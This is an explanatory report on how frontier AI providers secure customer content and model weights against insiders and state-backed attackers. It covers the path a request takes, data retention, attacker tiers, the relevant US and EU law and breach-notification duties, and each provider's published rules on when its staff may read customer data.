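# How frontier AI companies should protect customer data and model weights from insiders and state-backed hackers

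## What AI companies hold, and who might want it

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of its day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop such models and sell access to them. These providers hold customer content and model weights, both of which outsiders want. Customer content is the prompts, files and agent session data that customers send to a model, and the model's responses. Agent session data is the record of a model working through a task by itself, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the provider.

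Customers reach a model through three kinds of product. Consumer products are chat apps that individuals sign up for. Business products are the same kind of app, sold by the seat to an employer that administers the accounts. With the API (application programming interface), the customer's own software sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back. The rules for handling data depend on the product. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, individuals choose whether the company may train on their data, while organisations' data is not used for training by default. The rules can also differ between products used by the same customer. Anthropic offers a record of its staff viewing customer data that covers a company's API traffic but not its Claude Enterprise chat seats, according to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*.

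### Encryption, keys and least privilege

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can unscramble it. Encryption in transit protects data while it moves between two machines, and encryption at rest protects data on a disk. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists standard methods for both, with TLS 1.2 or higher for data in transit and AES-256 for data at rest.

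Both kinds of encryption are sound, but they protect against less than many customers suppose. A thief who steals a disk from a data centre cannot read the data on it, but an employee who opens the same record through the company's own review tool sees plain text, because the tool is allowed to use the key. Protection therefore depends on who can use the key, either directly or through a tool. Some providers let business customers hold the key themselves and revoke it, but the provider's servers still have to use the key to process the data.

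The usual safeguard against the employee with the review tool is least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access their task requires. A stricter form, just-in-time access, grants permission for one stated purpose and automatically withdraws it soon afterwards.

### The path of one request

Suppose a law firm's software sends a draft merger contract to a model through the API and asks for a summary.

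The contract is encrypted when it leaves the firm. For OpenAI's customers, it often goes first to an outside company. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, dated June 2026, includes Cloudflare, a content delivery network, for the API and the business products. For requests to its US and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses a Cloudflare service so that decryption takes place inside the chosen region. The contract is therefore briefly readable on machines that Cloudflare runs, and in principle whoever administers those machines could read it.

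The text has to be readable at two more points inside the provider. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines a research design, not the company's production systems. In that design, the two points are the API server, which splits the prompt into tokens (word fragments), and the inference server, which runs the model on accelerators (specialised chips). The weights are readable only at the inference server.

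The prompt and weights have to be decrypted because the model produces its answer by multiplying numbers that represent the prompt by the numbers in the weights, and the chips need the true values of both. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, rules them out as too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. So on an ordinary server, the prompt, the response and the weights all lie in memory as plain data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists what could read them there: the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the operating system, another tenant of the same machine, or someone with physical access. That means cloud administrators, the provider's own infrastructure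 engineers, and any technician or intruder who can get at the hardware. Cohere's *Security Model* gives much the same list. Cohere sells an encrypted alternative and so has a reason to stress the danger, but Anthropic concedes it too, since even its research design relies on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor.

Text can also remain in memory after the model has finished processing it. In tests for *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), researchers sent a request to a model that ran partly on a graphics chip, then searched the computer's ordinary memory and recovered nine tagged test strings from the prompt. They tested software that people run on their own machines. A provider's servers may clear memory more thoroughly, but moving the work to a graphics chip does not by itself clear the text from ordinary memory.

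The contract next goes through safety classifiers, automated systems that label text, images or audio as likely or unlikely to break the rules. OpenAI runs its classifiers in real time and combines them with human review, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Anthropic says its automated safety systems process content in a pipeline that gives no person interactive access. At this stage, only software can read the contract. Staff access, in which someone who works for the provider views the content, is a separate event.

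Then the provider stores the contract, possibly more than once. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may hold prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It separately stores the data its features need. It keeps data from its main endpoint for responses for 30 days by default, and saved conversations until the customer deletes them. Encrypted intermediate results from the prompt can stay on the accelerator machine for up to 24 hours. Approved customers can opt for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing, with stated exceptions. Anthropic requires at least 30 days of retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, with a temporary exemption for some eligible customers, according to its *Covered Models*.

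If a classifier flags the contract, people may review it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* limits human review of retained conversations to a small set of approved reviewers, who work through a controlled path. OpenAI may pass samples of flagged content to contractors. It lists TaskUs (Philippines) and Accenture (United States, Canada and the Philippines) as moderators for the API and ChatGPT Business, and Cinder as the supplier of the moderation platform, which keeps the samples only during the review. Images that may show child sexual abuse go to manual review even when the customer has zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Customer-support firms see content only if the customer attaches it to a support case.

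Backups are the easiest stage to forget. Anyone who can restore a backup can read the data in it, whatever rules protect the original. In its study of how to secure model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways around a company's main defences.

The whole path also depends on other suppliers. OpenAI lists six companies for cloud infrastructure (Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras) and Snowflake for data warehousing. Anthropic also uses several clouds. It stores data in the United States but may handle it in other countries where it or its affiliates operate, for safety review, product support or incident response. If the law firm had bought Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service instead, the retained text would stay in Amazon's cloud, and Amazon's administrators would matter more than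 Anthropic's.

### What a thief gains, and whether the owner can undo it

The contract is one of several kinds of thing that a provider holds, and losing each of them does a different sort of damage.

| Asset | What a thief gains | Can the owner undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer content | Contracts, source code, medical and legal questions; material for blackmail, fraud or trading on a deal | In part. A customer can change a password that someone pasted into a prompt. Nobody can make a rival forget a merger plan. |
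| Account metadata | Who uses the service, when and how much; billing records; names of staff to target with fake emails | Login secrets, yes. The history of use, no. |
| Safety flags | A list of accounts that a classifier has marked, with the kind of risk | No. The provider can delete or correct its own copy only. |
| Model weights | The whole model, free of the provider's restrictions and monitoring | No. |
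| Research secrets | Ways to build the next model more cheaply | No, though the value falls as the field moves on. |

AI companies make weaker promises about metadata than about content. OpenAI, for instance, lets customers choose the region where it stores their content, but excludes "system data" from that choice. It defines system data as account data, metadata and usage data without customer content, such as user profiles, billing information and usage statistics. If the law firm's mergers team used the service much more in the week before an announcement, an attentive outsider who saw the usage statistics might suspect a deal without reading any of the contract.

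Safety flags fall between content and metadata because the provider computes them from the customer's text, but they don't include any of it. In the system that OpenAI previewed in August 2026, its staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. That is far less than a transcript, but "self-harm, high severity" next to a named person's account is still sensitive, and it may be wrong. Providers can also keep flags longer than the text. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, an undated and apparently old policy, called for ordinarily deleting API prompts after 30 days but keeping safety classification scores for seven years.

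Training a frontier model costs far more than running a stolen copy. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run them, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024, and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The provider can close a customer's account but cannot shut down a copy in someone else's data centre. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time as already irreversibly leaked, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but it can still help someone do the same harm years later.

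Research secrets are smaller than weights, which makes them harder to guard in one respect. Weights run to terabytes, but an engineer can carry an architecture out of the building in their head, as RAND observes, and many more people need to know it. Research secrets can also leak through suppliers. In April 2026 The Next Web (2026) reported that a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to competing AI developers, had led several of them to investigate whether details of their training methods had been exposed. The report did not establish that any rival had obtained the methods.

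### Who might take them

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a provider's offices or systems, including contractors. The least capable attacker is an insider acting alone out of curiosity, such as a reviewer who looks up an ex-partner or a celebrity. This person has no budget, special tools or buyer. That makes it much harder for them to steal weights but hardly limits their ability to take customer content, which they can photograph from a screen they are allowed to use.

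A bribed or coerced employee has the same access as one acting alone, plus someone else's money, instructions and perhaps software. The sponsor of a planted employee can also pick the job before the person applies, then wait for years. RAND lists bribery, extortion and the placing of candidates under human intelligence, alongside the technical routes. Criminal groups can also attack from outside at scale, using stolen passwords and unpatched software flaws. They want money, and customer content attracts them because it can be ransomed quickly.

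State services can do all of the above at once. They can also afford methods that would cost a criminal more than they bring in. RAND interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways of attacking weights, and scored how feasible each was for five tiers of attacker, which are the basis of its security levels SL1 to SL5. Eight of these methods were probably out of reach for the lower three tiers but within reach of at least one of the top two. The price of a method can't be taken at face value here, because a state that has already built a hacking tool can reuse it on the next target for very little. A state also has legal and physical power over companies on its own soil.

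This ranking is rough. The categories overlap, because planted employees usually work for a criminal group or a state. The ranking also reflects what attackers can do, not how often they try. The experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about the strongest, but they did agree that insiders are a serious risk.

### Why weights and customer content belong in one account

The same people and systems guard customer data and model weights. A job advertisement, OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, describes a single team whose identity and access systems protect "model weights, customer data, and critical systems" across several clouds. An attacker who takes over such a system could reach everything it protects. The two are also stored together while a model runs. When a law firm submits a contract, the inference server holds the contract and the weights in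 the same memory at the same time, often on hardware that a third company owns.

Providers add some controls for one asset alone. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* mentions separate safeguards for unreleased weights, in addition to time-limited access for researchers. The assets can also leak separately. When a release of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code accidentally included internal source code, the company said no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Leak Did Not Expose Customer Data*.

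A cap on the rate of outgoing data can protect model weights without protecting customer data. Anthropic has raised the idea of extra limits of this kind on servers that hold readable weights. At a cap of 10 megabits per second, one terabyte of weights would take more than nine days to copy out, long enough for someone to notice. A 50-page contract, at roughly 150 kilobytes of text, would take about a tenth of a second.

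A provider can protect customer data by deleting it, but it has to keep the model weights to answer the next customer's request. If it erases a contract that a customer submitted, along with any backups, after 30 days, an intruder who breaks in on day 31 can't steal the contract but could still find the weights.

Some designs aim to protect both customer data and model weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for sealed hardware in which the provider decrypts queries and weights only inside the same protected boundary. Stealing the weights would then require breaking the protections that also guard users. Pattern Labs and Anthropic agree that one system can serve both aims, but treat them as independent aims that need separate designs. Their paper also covers only the period when a model is answering a request. Weights exist before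 then on the machines that train them, and an insecure backup would defeat the protection.

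## What the law and contracts require

A company that holds other people's data can owe them three kinds of duty. It may have to keep a promise, such as that its staff will not read customers' files without good reason. It may have to take reasonable measures to protect the data, even if it promised nothing. And if the protection fails, it may have to tell someone. Customers can enforce many of the promises in court. Enforcing the other two duties is mostly up to regulators, whose powers cover customer content much more fully than model weights.

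### Promises to customers

An AI provider usually makes its promises to a business customer in two documents. In the commercial terms, the provider promises to keep customer content confidential and, by default, not to train on it. The data processing agreement covers personal data, meaning information about identifiable living people, and European law dictates most of its contents. Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to process personal data, from a processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. When a law firm sends a client's contract to a model through the API, the firm is normally the controller and the provider is the processor.

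Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a controller may hire only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection. Their contract must require the processor to act only on documented instructions, put everyone with access under a duty of confidentiality, bind its subcontractors to the same obligations, delete or return the data when the service ends, and submit to audits. An employee who opens a customer's file out of curiosity puts the provider in breach of the rule on instructions, because the customer didn't instruct the provider to open it. Many customers accept a SOC 2 report, an outside accountant's report on the company's controls, instead of sending an auditor.

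The customer can sue, but it has to prove a loss, and providers' standard terms commonly cap their liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, with exceptions for things like wilful misconduct. A law firm that pays $20,000 a year for API access and loses a client over a leaked merger plan might recover no more than $20,000. Data protection authorities can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating Article 28 of the GDPR. People whose personal data the company mishandled can also claim compensation, including for distress. The GDPR protects the personal data of people named in the merger contract, but it doesn't cover the purchase price, so the firm has to rely mainly on its agreement with the provider to keep the price secret.

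The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act on a company's promises to the public. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it misrepresents or misleadingly omits something material to customers. Customers cannot sue under section 5, and the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. It can get an order, typically lasting twenty years, with penalties of over $50,000 per violation if the company later breaks it.

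The FTC's case against the ride-hailing company Uber centred on a promise much like the ones AI companies now make about staff access. In November 2014 an article reported that an Uber executive had suggested hiring people to look into the personal lives of journalists who criticised the company. The next day, journalists reported that Uber had an internal aerial tracking tool, called "God View", that displayed riders' personal information. Uber responded with a public statement that it prohibited employees at every level from accessing rider or driver data except for legitimate business purposes, and that data security specialists "closely monitored and audited" access "on an ongoing basis".

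The FTC's *Complaint* alleged that Uber's claim to monitor access to personal data was untrue. It said Uber built an automated monitoring system in December 2014 but did not design or staff it to cover thousands of employees and temporary workers, and stopped using it in about August 2015. From then until May 2016, according to the FTC, Uber failed to follow up promptly on alerts about possible misuse. For roughly the first six months of that period, it monitored access only to the accounts of a set of high-profile internal users, such as its own executives, and looked into access to other accounts only when one employee reported another.

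The FTC could bring this charge because Uber had told the public that it monitored employee access and, by the FTC's account, did not do so for long stretches. The FTC did not have to show that anyone had misused God View or that Uber's monitoring fell below an industry standard.

Uber settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids Uber to misrepresent how far it monitors or audits internal access to personal information, and requires it to run a privacy programme and obtain an outside assessment every two years for twenty years. The FTC toughened the settlement before approving it in October 2018, because Uber had hidden a second breach while the agency was investigating it. In 2016 intruders had found an access key in an engineer's code and taken, among other things, 25.6 million riders' and drivers' names and email addresses. Uber paid the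 intruders $100,000 and told the people affected a year later. It paid no fine for the original conduct, but under the final order it risks civil penalties if it fails to report certain future incidents to the FTC. *Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2018) supports the order but argues that the FTC should have additional authority.

AI companies make similar statements, such as Anthropic's assurance that only approved reviewers can read retained conversations. If that were untrue, the FTC could treat it as deception even if no reviewer had ever abused the access.

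FTC staff explained how section 5 applies to such companies in a January 2024 post, *AI Companies: Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments*. They wrote that a company that hosts models and sells access to them must honour its commitments wherever it made them, including in promotional material and online marketplaces. Leaving out a material fact can be as unlawful as stating a false one. They noted that the FTC had made companies delete models built on unlawfully obtained data, which would hurt an AI company more than most fines. They also warned that a provider can infer a business's size and growth rate from its API traffic, a danger the GDPR mostly does not cover. A provider that appropriates competitively significant information from its customers may violate competition law too. A month later, FTC staff added that it may be unfair or deceptive to loosen a privacy policy quietly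 and retroactively.

The January 2024 statement still stands, but it is staff guidance without the force of law, so companies would remain bound by section 5 even if the FTC deleted it. In March 2025, under new leadership, the FTC deleted more than 300 earlier posts from its website, and it removed more posts about AI later that year, according to Gizmodo. The statement was apparently still online in July 2026, but that is weak evidence that the present commissioners would bring such a case. The Uber order is a more reliable guide, because it shows the FTC acting on a false statement about staff access.

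### Reasonable measures for customer data

Section 5 also bans unfair practices, which the FTC can challenge even if the company broke no promise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The FTC applied this test to staff access to customer data in its 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's home security camera company.

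According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine had access to every customer's videos before September 2017, whether or not their work required it. The videos included footage from bedrooms and children's rooms. Ring stored them unencrypted and placed no restrictions on downloading them until July 2017. Between June and August 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, picking out cameras with names like "Master Bathroom". Ring's systems did not detect this, but a colleague noticed and reported it. Her supervisor at first told her it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts, and took the report further only after noticing that the man was viewing only videos of "pretty girls".

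Ring's handbook prohibited misuse of data, and employees signed an agreement to the same effect. Ring also narrowed access in stages after the 2017 incident, but the abuses continued. In January 2018 an employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her recordings. The next month a contractor built an unauthorised route into Ring's services to try to reach customers' videos. The FTC alleged that because Ring had no basic means of detecting improper access before February 2019, it "has no idea" how many other cases there were.

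The FTC charged Ring with one deceptive practice and two unfair ones. The deceptive practice was marketing that implied the cameras were a secure way to monitor private rooms. The first unfair practice was weak protection against attackers who guessed or reused customers' passwords, which led to the compromise of about 55,000 US accounts. The second was letting employees and contractors watch recordings of intimate spaces without customers' knowledge or consent. Ring's terms mentioned a right to use recordings for product improvement, but the FTC did not accept a clause buried in "dense and lengthy legalese" as adequate notice.

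Ring, like Uber, neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), which a federal judge signed that June, reads almost like a specification for staff access. People at Ring may review private recordings only for one of these reasons:

- to comply with the law or legal process
- to investigate suspected illegal activity
- to establish, exercise or defend Ring's legal rights
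- to prevent harm or financial loss
- because the user has expressly agreed, which takes more than accepting general terms of use

Ring also has to train its reviewers and make them attest that they will view recordings only for the stated purpose. It must limit each person's access to what the job needs, review that access at least once a year, log every time someone opens a recording, and encrypt recordings in transit and at rest. Outside assessors examine the programme for twenty years and may not rely primarily on management's assurances. Ring had to delete the recordings that staff had reviewed for research before March 2018, along with any models developed from them unless deletion was technically infeasible. It also paid $5.8 million, which the FTC earmarked for refunds.

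The order binds only Ring, but other companies can read it as a guide to what the FTC considers reasonable. A provider that gave all its engineers standing access to customers' chats (permission that stays on whether or not a task needs it) would find it hard to claim it didn't know the FTC might object. The permitted reasons for access are fairly broad, and an AI company could probably justify most safety reviews of flagged conversations as preventing harm. The order also gives Ring an incentive to lock out its own staff, because Ring doesn't have to log access to recordings that its employees cannot decrypt.

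European law states the duty to take reasonable measures outright. Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the harm a failure could cause. It gives encryption and regular testing as examples, without making either compulsory in every case. Controllers and processors must also take steps to ensure that people who work for them handle personal data only as the controller instructs, so the article covers employees who snoop as well as hackers. Fines for violating it run up to the same €10 million or 2% of turnover, and the maximum doubles if the authority finds a breach of the GDPR's basic principle of confidentiality. A company cannot satisfy Article 32 just by following its own weak security policy, because the authority decides afterwards what level of security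 was appropriate.

### Model weights: a required level or a published plan

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk, including their weights, and for their physical infrastructure. A model is presumed to be in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the requirement with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

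The Act does not define "adequate". The safety and security chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice explains much of what the word means for companies that choose to sign the code. A signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company should expect. The signatory must then adopt measures that meet the goal. The code lists many, including a register of every stored copy of the weights, encryption, strict limits on who can access the weights through software, and background checks on people who might obtain them. A company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

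The code therefore sets a minimum well below the top of RAND's scale. A company has considerable discretion in deciding whether it "expects" a threat from a foreign intelligence service, and so whether it has to plan for one. A company that does not sign the code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying with Article 55.

California and New York have each passed a law that mostly requires companies to publish a plan and follow it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover, among other subjects, how the company secures unreleased weights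 against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that bring it close to the Californian law. Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing in detail how they secure unreleased weights. The act does not define "unreleased", but the natural reading includes the secret weights of a model that the company sells through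 an API.

Neither state sets a minimum strength for the protection. A developer could comply by writing that it defends its weights only against amateurs and then doing so. It could also weaken its security later, though in New York it would have to publish the revised framework and a justification within thirty days. It may redact, to protect its cybersecurity, parts of what it publishes, so outsiders may not see the details they need to judge the plan. It has to describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

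Both laws add a penalty for ignoring the plan. The RAISE Act forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Much as with the rule the FTC applied to Uber, the company chooses its promise and the state enforces it. The New York attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private parties cannot sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. SB 53 also leaves enforcement to California's attorney general, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum is at least 3%.

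The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that safety will depend partly on "frontier developers taking due care", and New York copied the sentence. Neither legislature turned due care into a requirement for securing weights, though both seem to have known they were leaving this out.

Anthropic's policy proposal *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require more than the states do. Developers would have to maintain a security programme that is robust to external and insider threats and "scaled to the consequences of compromise", test it regularly with simulated attacks, and give a government agency detailed documentation on request. The required level of security would rise with the danger of the model, but how much would depend on the agency, since the proposal does not specify a class of attacker that developers must be able to stop.

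### Who has to be told

Rules on notification differ in what sets them off, how quickly the company has to act and whom it has to tell.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 (controller) | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Data protection authority |
| GDPR, Article 33 (processor) | Any breach of personal data | Without undue delay | The controller, often the business customer |
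| GDPR, Article 34 | Breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | The people concerned |
| EU code of practice (signatories) | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | The Commission's AI Office |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident; for weights, only access or theft that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
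| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority |
| US securities rules (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | Cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors | 4 business days after that judgement | Investors, by public filing |

US states also have breach notification laws. Most cover only listed kinds of personal data, such as a name together with a Social Security number, or an email address together with its password. Ignoring these laws can be expensive. Uber paid no fine under its FTC order, but in 2018 it paid state attorneys general $148 million over concealing the 2016 breach.

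The November 2025 breach at Mixpanel is a useful test case because it involved an AI company's customers but none of their content. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, to study activity on its API website. An attacker copied a dataset containing names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. OpenAI told customers that the attacker had obtained no prompts, responses, passwords or API keys. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on November 9 and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on November 25. OpenAI announced the breach the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

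Names and email addresses are personal data, so the GDPR applied to any Europeans in the dataset. Mixpanel, as processor, had to inform OpenAI without undue delay. OpenAI was most likely the controller, since these were its own account records. If so, it had 72 hours to notify a data protection authority unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. That exception would be hard to claim, because a list of confirmed OpenAI customers would help someone send them convincing fake emails. The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, and European regulators treat it as aware once its processor has informed it. The period may therefore have begun before the dataset arrived on November 25, if Mixpanel's first warning was specific enough to count.

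Most of the American rules did not apply to the breach. SB 53 was not yet in force, and it would not have covered the breach anyway because the attacker did not access model weights. Neither OpenAI nor Mixpanel was a listed company, so the disclosure rules for listed companies did not apply. Most state breach laws do not cover names and email addresses without passwords. Data processing agreements would not have helped much either, because they cover the data that a provider handles for its customers, not the provider's own records about them. So an American business using OpenAI's API probably had no legal right to the warning it received.

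If a thief copied only the weights of an unreleased model from an American provider, the business customers' agreements would give them no right to be told. The GDPR might apply if the thief could extract personal data from the weights, because a data protection authority could then treat the theft as a breach under Article 33. Models sometimes memorise personal data, and in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, concluded that a model trained on such data is not automatically anonymous.

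SB 53 and the RAISE Act both count theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Nobody has been hurt on the day of the theft, so neither law requires the company to report it then. If someone used the stolen model to cause deaths a year later, the duty to report would arise only after those deaths, too late for a warning to prevent them. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't require an earlier report, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft is not one until somebody has been injured or killed.

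Each law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can mean more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. But a model has to be involved in a particular way, for instance by helping to create a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. Stealing a model's weights does not meet this condition by itself. SB 53 also excludes lost equity value, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, so a Californian developer could not count a fall in its own market value towards the $1 billion.

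If the provider or its parent were a listed company, as Google's parent Alphabet is, US securities rules would require it to disclose a material theft. The company decides whether the theft is material and must do so without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can delay disclosure on national security grounds. The theft would plainly be material for a company whose main asset is the stolen model, but Alphabet could argue that the theft of a research model it never meant to sell was not. A private company has no such duty until its shares are registered for sale to the public.

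The European code of practice is the only rule in the table that treats the theft of weights as reportable in itself. A signatory would have five days to inform the AI Office, which must protect confidential information in such reports. For a company that has not signed, the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident applies, and it requires harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. The Act may not cover a model that exists only inside an American company.

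Anthropic's proposal would close most of this gap in the United States. It would require any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights to be reported within 15 days, even if it harmed no one. The agency receiving the report would share it with relevant federal agencies and national laboratories, but the report would be exempt from public records laws.

If a private American company's model weights were stolen but no customer data was taken, the company could currently keep the theft from its customers, rival developers and the public without breaking the law. None of the American rules in the table would require it to tell a government agency either. After an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, the company told its staff but not the public, reportedly for similar reasons.

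A company does not always have to tell people that it failed to protect their data. Suppose a contractor, for amusement, reads an American user's chats about a failing marriage. Most state breach laws do not include such chats in the types of data they cover, the FTC Act gives the user no right to be told, and the company can treat the incident as a staff disciplinary matter. If the user is in the EU, the same act is a personal data breach, which the company must report to the data protection authority unless it is unlikely to put the user at risk. The company has to tell the user only if it considers the risk high.

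## Which employees may read customer content, and when

Staff access means that a provider's employee or contractor views customer content. When software reads a conversation without showing it to anyone, that is automated processing, which providers apply to almost every prompt. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft (which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud) all publish rules on when their staff may view customer content. They give themselves more freedom with consumer chats than with business data.

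### Consumer products

OpenAI lets a limited number of authorised staff read consumer chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support or fix faults, handle legal matters, and improve its models. Users can opt out of the last of these. Outside service providers may read chats for the same reasons.

Anthropic has a shorter list. By default, its employees cannot read a consumer's conversation unless the user agreed to share it when giving feedback, or designated members of the Trust & Safety team need it to enforce the usage policy. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a subset of Gemini chats to improve Google's services and enforce its rules. Microsoft has people review some conversations with the consumer version of Copilot for similar reasons.

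| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and rule enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Support and fixing faults | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Improving products or models | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only if the user agrees to share feedback | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep Activity" | Yes |
| Legal matters | Yes | Not listed | For some feedback | Not listed |
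| Readers from outside the company | Service providers | Not mentioned | Service providers | Research organisations |

Anthropic may still access customer content for reasons it doesn't list. For example, it would have to comply with a valid court order for a user's chats whether or not it lists legal matters as a reason.

Opting out stops human review of chats for some purposes but not others. When a Gemini user turns off Keep Activity, reviewers no longer read future chats to improve Google's services, but Google still keeps those chats for 72 hours, and people may read them for safety. If the user sends feedback about an answer, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files, for specially trained teams to review. Similarly, if a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, according to its *How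 your data is used to improve model performance*.

Once a person has reviewed a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to service providers, but any name, employer or diagnosis that the user typed remains in the text.

Microsoft offers no way to opt out of human review of Copilot chats, and its explanations of why people read them differ somewhat. *How does AI data collection work?* (Microsoft, 2026) calls human review rare and limited to tightly controlled situations such as debugging or preventing misuse. Microsoft's privacy FAQ adds that trained experts may read conversations to build and improve models, and that outside research organisations can help review logs, for example to study how people search for extremist content. It is safer to assume that the FAQ's broader account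 applies.

### Business products

The rules on reading business customers' content are narrower, but they can differ between two products from the same company. According to a summary by the privacy software company Usercentrics, OpenAI's employees may open ChatGPT Enterprise conversations only to resolve incidents, to recover conversations with the user's explicit permission, or where the law requires it. For API data, the permitted purposes are engineering support, investigating possible abuse and legal compliance, and "specialized third-party contractors" may also have access, according to OpenAI wording captured in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. A bank that gives its staff ChatGPT Enterprise and builds its customer app on the API therefore has two sets of people who may read its data.

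OpenAI approves some API customers for zero data retention, which normally leaves staff nothing to read. It may withdraw that approval from a customer for particular models, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

Anthropic publishes a closed list of reasons for staff access to API content covered by its access record. Staff may view content for a safety or usage-policy investigation, or while investigating an incident affecting the customer's organisation. Two further reasons apply to preserving content as evidence. The list does not include training or routine support.

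Google's rules depend on whether the customer pays. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the Gemini API, Google keeps prompts and responses for 55 days, and only its authorised employees may assess what automated systems have flagged. On the free tier, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allow human reviewers to read and annotate any input and output to improve its products, after Google disconnects the data from the customer's account, API key and project. If a start-up tests a prototype on the free tier with real patients' letters, those reviewers may read the letters.

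In its separate cloud service, Google may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days so that authorised employees can assess them. Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt, and other customers can ask to opt out. These terms exclude models that Google designates as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI", so its most capable models may have different terms.

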